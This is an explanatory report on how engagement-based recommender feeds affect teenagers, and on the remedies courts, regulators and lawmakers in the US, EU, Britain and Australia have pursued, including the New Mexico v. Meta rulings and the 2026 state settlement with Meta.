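The changes in people's feeds fit this account. Video games, anime, sport and celebrity entertainment took up a larger share of recommendations, while books, cars and rural life took up a smaller share. Categories that had appeared more often alongside celebrity videos before the experiment generally gained more. The researchers also considered five other explanations.

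| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The videos persuaded people to enjoy late-night viewing | An effect that fades with the message | Late-night use stayed higher for eight weeks |
| The videos were a novelty | Extra viewing of the reminders themselves | The mix of videos changed across many categories |
| The videos briefly drew attention | An effect that ends with the boost | The effect outlasted the boost |
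| The videos advertised the celebrities | More willingness to watch celebrity-related videos in particular | People watched more of what they were shown in nearly every category, related or not |
| People formed a habit | More of what they already watched | The mix of videos changed |

Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change either. That counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people like the app more.

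The evidence for learning is good but indirect, since the researchers could not inspect the model. Feeds also changed very little. Celebrity entertainment, for instance, rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations. Most of the extra viewing would therefore have to come from better choices within each category, which the researchers propose but did not observe directly. They expected the system to learn most about users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

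Habit deserves more weight than they give it. Late-night use stayed elevated for longer than total use did, as one would expect if a week of staying up late made people more likely to do it again. The system's learning and the user's habit could easily reinforce each other.

The experiment did not measure sleep or well-being, so it does not establish how much harm the extra use did. It does show how a well-meant change can mislead a company, since a quality rating that rewarded healthy messages would have counted every reminder as a success. A guardrail on late-night use would have caught the problem within a week, but only if someone had thought to set one for a campaign meant to reduce such use.

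### Users, creators and ranking as one system

De Pasquale and colleagues apply control theory to recommender systems. Engineers use the same mathematics to design thermostats and autopilots, where they expect the thing being controlled to keep responding. In a recommender system, users, creators and the recommender each have a state that changes over time, such as a user's opinions or the model's estimates, and each one's output is an input to the others.

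Their simplest example has users with opinions x between 0 and 1. At each step the system recommends an item with stance r, and the user moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

next x = (1 − α)x + αr

To maximise engagement, the system shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, two users who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps, so the gap between them grows from 0.04 to 0.67. Moving them both back to the middle once would achieve little, because the same rule would soon drive them apart again, so a lasting remedy has to change the rule. If a fifth of recommendations are random, a user who stays above the midpoint drifts towards 0.9 on average instead of 1. In this model, that also reduces engagement, because people engage most with what they agree with.

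Adding random items is a crude way to increase variety. A ranking system that must give each viewpoint some exposure can pick items that differ from the user's opinion but suit their other interests, and so lose less engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues also prefer to meet such goals over a period of time rather than in every feed. That leaves more room for good recommendations, though a monthly average could hide a single night of very bad ones.

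In a second model, two groups of users start out equal in size, but the system serves one slightly worse, and people who get no recommendation leave. New users tend to resemble those who remain, so the worse-served group shrinks to a small minority. A company that tracked average satisfaction might see it rise as the unhappiest users left. It would notice the damage only if it followed the people who left or compared everyone originally assigned to each version of the system.

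These are illustrations, and their results depend on the assumptions. Real people also engage with posts they find offensive, as the authors acknowledge. The general lesson about one-off fixes is better supported, because the sleep-reminder experiment found a similar response on a real platform.

### User controls and feeds without personalisation

A company could keep its ranking objective and let users adjust their own feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that when people use controls such as "see less like this", their choices agree well with survey answers and quality ratings. But usage is often low, so most people get the default feed. Controls don't always work, either. The British teenagers Winstone's team interviewed had tapped "Not interested" to little effect. Language models could make controls easier to use by letting people describe what they want in ordinary words, but a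 teenager would still have to make the effort to write the request.

Switching personalisation off is a blunter remedy, most commonly done with a reverse-chronological feed. Twitter kept a group of users on such a feed from 2016. They saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, but the share of mildly abusive posts was about 8% higher. Overall, they saw roughly a third less mild abuse. In most companies' tests, the "chronological" feed also keeps some quality filters and variety rules, so a purely chronological feed might do worse.

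Moehring and colleagues argue that eliminating personalisation "aims at the wrong target", and would rather regulate the pursuit of engagement. A chronological feed makes no sense on a service such as Netflix. Personalisation also helps people find good material, and systems that rank by predicted survey answers or by bridging may depend on it.

Moehring and colleagues' argument is persuasive for most adults but weaker for vulnerable teenagers. Personalisation turns a few seconds of lingering into a feed full of sad videos. Without it, a platform would stop concentrating such videos on the teenagers who linger on them, even if it didn't know which videos were harmful. Moehring and colleagues allow for this by proposing that minors should by default get a system designed for their long-term benefit, or a feed without personalisation if the platform knows too little about what benefits them.

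### Whether engagement and welfare can be reconciled

Optimists can point to several changes that improved feeds with little or no loss to companies. YouTube's watch time recovered after it demoted tabloid-style videos, and people spent more time on X when their feeds were less polarising. Facebook's users became less active in the long run without the quality terms in its ranking, and their activity did not fall when it stopped rewarding angry reactions. On this view, much of the conflict comes from bad measurement. Companies run short tests on signals that are easy to collect. If they ran longer tests and asked users more questions, they would find that better feeds benefit them too. Language models strengthen the case by making it cheaper to judge what a post contains.

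Pessimists reply that these gains will run out. Once a company has made every change that raises both engagement and welfare, it will have to choose between them. Long tests reveal harms that make people leave, but habit and the fear of missing out keep people on platforms that are bad for them. Harm to a trafficking victim or a school never shows up in retention, however long the test. Welfare also includes goals that can conflict. Adding news to people's feeds made them less polarised but gave them worse experiences.

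Both arguments hold, for different harms. Clickbait annoys the people who click on it, so a company that plans for the long term has its own reasons to remove it. Late-night scrolling is a harder case, because the company benefits from the extra hours that keep users awake. Unwanted contact is harder still. YouTube recovered its lost watch time in less than three months, whereas Meta's growth team expected private accounts to still be reducing the number of teenagers on Instagram after five years. Better measurement would not have changed Meta's decision about private accounts unless the company had also given weight to the unwanted contact they prevented.

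## What courts and regulators have required

Courts and regulators can make a company take account of a harm it would otherwise ignore, by making it pay for the harm or ordering it to change. In the United States, anyone seeking either remedy over a recommendation must first address whether a platform that suggests a stranger's account to a child is responsible for its own conduct, like a firm that sells a faulty car, or is publishing what other people have supplied.

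### Publishing or conduct

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It clearly protects a company that hosts a user's defamatory post. Personalised feeds came later, and federal appeal courts disagree about whether Section 230 also protects a company's choice of who sees the post.

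| Ruling | What the plaintiffs blamed | Did Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|
| *Force v. Facebook* (Second Circuit, 2019) | Suggestions of friends, groups and posts, which they said helped Hamas | Yes, with one judge dissenting in part |
| *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (Ninth Circuit, 2019) | A site that suggested discussion groups and sent alerts, through which a man found a heroin dealer | Yes |
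| *Lemmon v. Snap* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | A Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed, which they said encouraged dangerous driving | No |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (Third Circuit, 2024) | A recommended video of a choking "challenge", which a ten-year-old girl died copying | No |
| *M.P. v. Meta* (Fourth Circuit, 2025) | Facebook's ranking, which they said radicalised a man who murdered nine churchgoers | Yes |

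The majority in *M.P.* reasoned that deciding which posts to show, and in what order, is a publisher's ordinary work, like an editor's choices for a front page. The judges in *Anderson* reasoned that TikTok's selection was its own speech, and so was not information provided by someone else. In 2023 the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, without settling the point.

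Judge Robert Katzmann's dissent in *Force* matters most for account recommendations. He thought that when Facebook suggests a friend, Facebook itself, not a user, is telling the two people that they might like to know each other. On his view, a court could hold a company responsible for introducing an offender to a child, even if it could not hold the company responsible for anything either of them posted.

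Companies also rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to interfere with speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. The Court did not decide whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". An engagement-based score comes close to that description because it adds up predictions of what the user will do. But the company also applies its own standards when it removes spam and demotes posts it considers poor, so a court could protect one part of a feed and not another.

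The two defences are hard to reconcile, because a company describes its ranking as its own expression when it claims First Amendment protection, but as a way of passing on other people's expression when it claims Section 230 immunity. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit treated the first claim as defeating the second. But a newspaper's choice of which letters to print is both its own expression and an act of publishing, and Section 230 was written to protect publishing. The Fourth Circuit's reading seems closer to the words of the law, although the Third Circuit's seems to fit better with how a personalised feed works.

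Plaintiffs in the recent cases have mostly avoided the problem with a product-design theory. They argue that the company could have made features such as autoplay and infinite scroll safer whatever its users posted. *Lemmon* shows why this can succeed, since Snap could have withdrawn its speed filter without changing any messages. The theory is strongest against the features that have least to do with ranking. A company can stop sending notifications at night without changing the feed, but it can't change how much weight replies carry in the ranking without changing which posts appear.

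### The Los Angeles verdict and what followed

The first of thousands of personal claims to reach a jury came from a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, or K.G.M. She said that her use of social media had turned into an addiction in childhood and had made her mental health worse. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

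In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set aside the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is true, but it doesn't rebut the verdict, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only one.

The verdict is weak evidence about the effects of ranking. The jury considered one young woman's history and could not know how she would have fared on a reverse-chronological feed. During the trial, the companies repeatedly objected that questions were about content rather than design, and the appeal may depend on whether a jury can separate the two. If endless scrolling harms a girl because of what she sees, it is harder to argue that Section 230 does not apply.

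Courts chose Kaley's case as a bellwether, a test case whose result does not bind the others but helps both sides to estimate what they are worth. Since then the companies have avoided a second verdict:

- In July a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial. Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, reports that YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him.
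- The first school district chosen for trial, Breathitt County, settled with all four companies.
- In October two young women identified as S.J. and K.D.B. were due to face Meta and Snap. They said that they had used YouTube from as early as age 3 and the other platforms from about 9. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one of them shortly before the trial and with the other on 30 October, after jury selection had begun.
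- Snap settled with both the following Monday, which ended the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

Settlements compensate the people who sued but produce no findings about what harmed them. They also leave a single $6 million award as the main guide to thousands of claims. Companies have a reason to settle the cases they are most likely to lose.

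### New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two phases. The first concerned what Meta had told people. In March 2026 a jury decided that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. The judge had told jurors to count the under-18s in New Mexico who used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if informed. The penalty was therefore for deception, and a company that clearly disclosed the same risks but changed nothing else might not have owed it.

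In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a continuing harm to the health or safety of the community. Zweifel-Keegan, in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site*, compares the theory to those used against polluting factories and makers of lead paint. Of the legal theories in these cases, public nuisance is the closest to Pigou's charge on smoke. Witnesses described costs to people who had made no agreement with Meta, including teachers, hospital staff and police officers. One state investigator said that officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation in New Mexico, because no human at the company had looked at them first.

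In August Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm and to follow protective measures for five years. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) states that Meta's features recommend vulnerable children's accounts to predators, and predators' accounts to vulnerable children, when the algorithms predict engagement. The judge relied on some of the internal documents that other courts had seen, and on Arturo Béjar's testimony that "the product is very good at connecting people with interests". He also cited a statement in a 2023 internal Meta presentation that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms".

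Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state, told the court that Meta could optimise for goals other than engagement, such as education or well-being. He said it could also ask users more often what they value, rely less on impulsive behaviour, and measure value over longer periods. He had found that Meta commonly ran very short experiments. The judge accepted that engagement is not the only possible objective.

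#### How strong the evidence of harm was

Zachary Ward, a health modelling expert for the state, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 has a mental health concern that would not exist without social media, and that these children make up 21% of those with any mental health concern. Together, these figures imply that about 48% of children in that age group (0.10 ÷ 0.21) have at least one concern, so the definition must be broad.

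They also imply a large effect. If distress follows a bell curve and social media shifts everyone equally, lowering the share above the threshold from 48% to 38% takes a shift of about 0.26 SD. The large deactivation experiment of 2020 found 0.04 to 0.06 SD, and the small trials that probably overstate the benefit found 0.19 to 0.28 SD. Adults who quit one app for six weeks are a poor model of teenagers who grow up with several, so Ward could be right. But his analysis rested on a review of published research and a 2023 state survey, adjusted for the other influences it recorded, and a single survey can't establish whether social media use causes distress or distress causes social media use.

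His estimate also covers all social media. Biedscheid cited figures showing that 50% of American teenagers used Instagram daily in 2024, compared with 57% for TikTok and 73% for YouTube. He found that Meta shares responsibility with those companies and required it to repair the nuisance only to the extent of its own contribution. Nobody has a good method for working out that contribution, since the same teenager often uses all three platforms.

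#### What the judge ordered and what he left alone

The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the winning side, lists the measures Meta must take. The company must improve its age checks, limit the time under-18s spend on its apps, stop sending them notifications overnight, hide their like counts by default, block them from sending or receiving nude images, warn users prominently about risks, and report to the court twice a year. The list includes "[e]nhanced sextortion and exploitation safeguards" but no separate rule on which accounts Instagram may suggest to whom.

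New Mexico had also sought changes to Meta's algorithms, which the state said create harmful feedback loops. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (2026) reports that the judge refused to order them and also declined to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, he reasoned that changing features the whole industry uses could unreasonably damage Meta's competitive position. It might also conflict with the First Amendment and Section 230, because those features directly affect how content appears. He wrote that such rules need "legislative or executive branch action".

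Both reasons would apply more strongly to the ranking itself, which decides what content appears. So Biedscheid rejected Section 230 as a defence against liability but treated it as a limit on what he could order. Although he found that engagement-based recommendations harm children, he did not stop Meta from ranking by engagement.

Account recommendations seem an easier case than he may have allowed. A rule against suggesting minors to adults they don't know would not remove any posts from anyone's feed. Meta says it already withholds such suggestions from adults it finds suspicious, so a court could have made that practice binding and required evidence that it works. The rule should also put Meta at only a modest competitive disadvantage, since minors made up a small share of Instagram's suggestions to ordinary adults.

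Meta said it would appeal. It had warned before the second phase that it might withdraw from the state if it had to meet impractical demands, according to DRG News (2026). In October another New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, but that case concerned false statements about privacy and hate speech on Facebook.

### The states' settlement

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties. Eight days later Meta settled with them and almost every other state, while denying the allegations. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (Calvert, 2026) groups the claims into three kinds: that Meta had misled people about risks, used features that induce compulsive use in minors, and collected data from children under 13 without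 their parents' consent. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has approved the deal.

Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. About $12 billion is guaranteed. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to around $18 billion, the figure in many headlines. For teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, Meta also agreed to:

- a limit of two hours a day across both apps together
- a default block on use between midnight and 6 a.m.
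- no push notifications during school hours, unless a supervising parent changes the setting
- hidden like counts, and a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- the option of a chronological feed without personalisation
- better methods of telling children, teenagers and adults apart.

#### The part that depends on rivals

Meta must pay roughly $5 billion of the total only if its competitors accept similar limits and pay comparable sums. Calvert lists those competitors as Google, which owns YouTube, and TikTok, while Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap. They could qualify by settling with the states, becoming subject to equivalent laws, or complying voluntarily under verification. Meta would then lengthen its night-time block and tighten the daily limit.

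This arrangement addresses the problem that two platforms might each accept a rule only if it bound them both. Binding both also matters because a teenager who reaches two hours on Instagram can open TikTok. On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same protections. If they do, Meta owes an extra $5.3 billion, so either it values having its competitors follow the same rules at more than that or it expects them to decline.

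The industry-wide condition may lapse if a similar new app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four consecutive months. Under another clause, any stricter terms Meta grants one state must extend to every state. This protects states with less bargaining power, but it also gives Meta more reason to refuse concessions.

#### Defaults, fees and a confidential audit

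The optional chronological feed is the only term that directly affects how posts are ranked, and few teenagers may use it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that leaving attention-maximising feeds on by default puts the burden back on young people and their parents, and points to internal data showing that optional safety tools often reach few of the people they are meant to protect. If 5% of teenagers switched to the chronological feed and their use fell by a fifth, as adults' did in the 2020 election experiment, average use across all teenagers would fall by 1%. If the chronological feed were the default and 70% kept it, average use would fall by 14%.

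Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* complains more broadly that capturing attention is the business model, and that the payment of about $1.7 billion a year equals roughly ten days of Meta's profit. The payment's form matters more than its size. Most of the money is a fixed sum, like the flat fee in the earlier example of two ranking rules, so Meta will owe the same guaranteed amount whether its next ranking model is less harmful or more. The threat of further lawsuits does vary with harm, but slowly and unreliably.

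An independent auditor, approved by Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, will have access to the company's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations do not otherwise bind the company. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, welcomed the checks but told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents could not see, for example, how often Instagram puts children in contact with dangerous adults, and outside researchers could not check the figures. Béjar wants measures of the harm that young people themselves report, because Meta's statistics count mainly what its systems detect.

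New Mexico, which had already won its own case, did not join the settlement. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement "still represents real progress", though he considers it weaker than his state's court order. Both the settlement and the order limit time, notifications and like counts, but neither changes what the default feed optimises.

### Duties to manage risk in Europe and Britain

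The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose, including risks to minors and mental health, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Act lists changing recommender systems as one possible step. It also requires yearly independent audits and at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

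In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks these rules. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed how they might lead to compulsive use, particularly by children at night. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender system, the kind of changes Biedscheid thought he could not order. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach, and the company can reply or offer changes before any decision. TikTok rejected the findings.

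A risk duty requires a company to limit harm without specifying how much is allowed. The company first estimates the harm itself, then argues with the regulator over whether it is low enough. This suits a system that changes every week, because the duty still applies after engineers replace the model. But it also rewards a company for not learning about harms it would then have to reduce. The Act tries to offset this by requiring audits and giving approved researchers access to data.

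Britain's rules are more specific. Under codes that Ofcom has enforced since July 2025, services whose recommender systems put children at risk must filter children's feeds to exclude pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also give less prominence to some other harmful material, such as violent content. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

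Unlike the terms Meta accepted in the United States, this rule limits what the ranking system may show. It applies to each post separately, so exercise and recipe videos like those in Firullo's feed would probably pass the filter, however many a child saw. A rule against concentrating a feed on one topic would have to limit how often the topic returns, whatever the individual posts contain.

### Australia's age limit

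Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required the largest social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not penalise children or parents. The eSafety Commissioner reported that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, which is nearly two for every Australian aged 8 to 15.

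The number measures what companies did in the first weeks. It doesn't show how many children stopped using the services, because one child may have had several accounts, and some may have opened new ones with a false age. The law covers accounts but not viewing, so a child can still watch public videos without logging in. That child gets fewer recommendations based on a long personal history, which may make the feed narrow less, but loses any protections attached to a teenager's account.

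Measuring the effect on mental health is harder, because the limit took effect across the whole country at once and left no similar group of Australian children outside it. Researchers could compare people just under 16 with those just over. But if the limit helps mainly by changing how whole friendship groups spend their time, the older group may benefit too, and the comparison would understate the effect. It would also miss any benefit of spending ages 11 to 15 offline, which will not be visible in 17-year-olds for years. An evaluation that eSafety is running with Stanford University's Social Media Lab will follow young people and their parents for at least two years. A full year of data will not exist until the limit's first anniversary on 10 December 2026.

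The strongest argument for Australia's national limit is that it addresses the collective trap by taking most of a child's classmates off the apps too, which no change to ranking can do.

### Feed laws in California and New York

Two American states have passed laws on how feeds are ranked. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (2024) forbids companies from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines such a feed as one based on information about the user, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. From January 2027, companies will have to take reasonable steps to find out whether a user is a minor, rather than act only on what they already know.

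NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed rule as a whole. The judges reasoned that some personalised feeds may express a company's views and others may not, so each company would have to show what its own feed expresses. They blocked a rule on displaying like counts. In New Mexico, by contrast, the judge ordered Meta to hide like counts but did not order changes to its feed.

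New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) also requires parental consent for personalised feeds and for notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The state's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after she completes them.

Both laws regulate feeds according to whether they are personalised. A feed that ranked posts by a teenager's own answers about what was worth their time would need a parent's consent, while a feed that showed everyone the most furiously debated posts in the country might not. This is why Moehring and colleagues said that such rules target the wrong thing. Compliance is easy to check, however, because an inspector can establish whether a feed uses a child's watch history much more readily than whether its objective serves the child's interests.

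Congress has not passed a national rule. Blackburn notes in *After Meta's Historic Settlement, Congress Must Protect Children Online* that the Kids Online Safety Act cleared a Senate committee in August 2026. The bill would require platforms to prevent foreseeable dangers to children, including sexual abuse and self-harm. This requirement is closer to the European duty than to California's rule about feeds.

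### What each remedy touches

The table sorts these measures by the part of the service they change.

| Part of the service | Measures | What the measure leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Australia's under-16 limit | Feeds for everyone aged 16 or over |
| For how long | Time limits in New Mexico and the states' settlement; the settlement's night-time block | What a teenager sees in the permitted hours |
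| Which features | Hidden like counts, fewer notifications, banned filters | The order of posts and the choice of suggested accounts |
| What the ranker may show or use | Britain's filters; California's and New York's consent rules; the settlement's optional feed | What personalised feeds optimise |
| What the ranker optimises | The EU's risk duties, if the Commission enforces them that way | The company's own targets for growth |

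American courts have mostly required measures from the second and third rows of the table. These measures can still help. An internal Meta presentation from 2022, quoted in the New Mexico findings, reported that 7.4% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed late-night use that was probably displacing sleep, and a block from midnight would affect those users. But neither a time limit nor a hidden like count would stop Instagram from suggesting a child's account to an offender, which takes only seconds and can happen during the day.

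### Speech, privacy and lost benefits

Critics see much of this as an attack on speech. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that an adult who sends sexual images to a minor breaks the law, while a neutral messaging service that knows nothing about it does not. It adds that books, films and television also show minors distressing things, and nobody accuses their publishers of unfair practices. The first point is sound for private messages but weaker for account recommendations, because the platform starts the contact and Meta had already labelled some of the adults as suspicious. The second comparison is weak because a recommender system, unlike a film, can choose what a depressed viewer sees next based on what they watched for longest.

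Lawfare compares the settlement to "jawboning", in which officials use threats to obtain restrictions on speech that they could not impose by law. Calvert reports a similar criticism, that a statute requiring some of the changes would fail under the First Amendment. The parties declared in the settlement that they signed it freely, and a judge approved it. Much of the states' case also concerned deception, which the First Amendment protects far less than editorial choices. But a company facing a claim for $200 billion may give up rights that a court would have upheld, and some of the speech at stake belongs to teenagers who had no say in the settlement. The objection is strongest against the limits on when teenagers may read and post, and weakest against requirements to disclose risks or stop collecting young children's data.

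Nearly every measure depends on age checks to identify children. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Meta Settlement Proves the Child Safety Movement Was Right* praises the settlement for setting error limits of 3% for ages 13 to 15 and 10% for ages 16 and 17, which Australia's law lacks. If these limits refer to the share of teenagers whom Meta may mistake for adults, they are far below its earlier internal estimate of 30–40%. With a classifier that catches 90% of offenders, a rule against suggesting suspicious adults and teenagers to each other would then block 81–87% of the dangerous suggestions, instead of about 59%.

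The burden of age checks falls partly on adults. In March 2024 Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico and 1,031,000 adults. If an age check wrongly judged 5% of the adults to be minors (an invented rate), about 52,000 would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's limits, more than one for every four real teenagers. Proof may mean a face scan or an identity document, which a company could leak and which ends anonymity for people who have good reasons to want it. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* explains that federal privacy law prevents a court from making Meta demand personal data from children under 13, though the order tells the company to seek proof of age from users it believes to be that young. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, says that age checks can protect privacy but are "not easy" to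 do well.

Changes to ranking need age checks only if they apply to children alone. A platform could make a change for all users without checking ages, such as no longer treating a few extra seconds on a video about self-harm as a sign of interest.

Restrictions also remove benefits. Biedscheid found that social media helps people keep in touch with family, brings customers to small businesses, and gives members of marginalised groups a community they may lack nearby. An age limit removes these benefits for every child below it, including those the feed never harmed. A time limit reduces them for the heaviest users, who may include the loneliest. A rule that changed only which strangers Instagram suggests, or how often it repeats a topic, would let a 14-year-old keep their support group.
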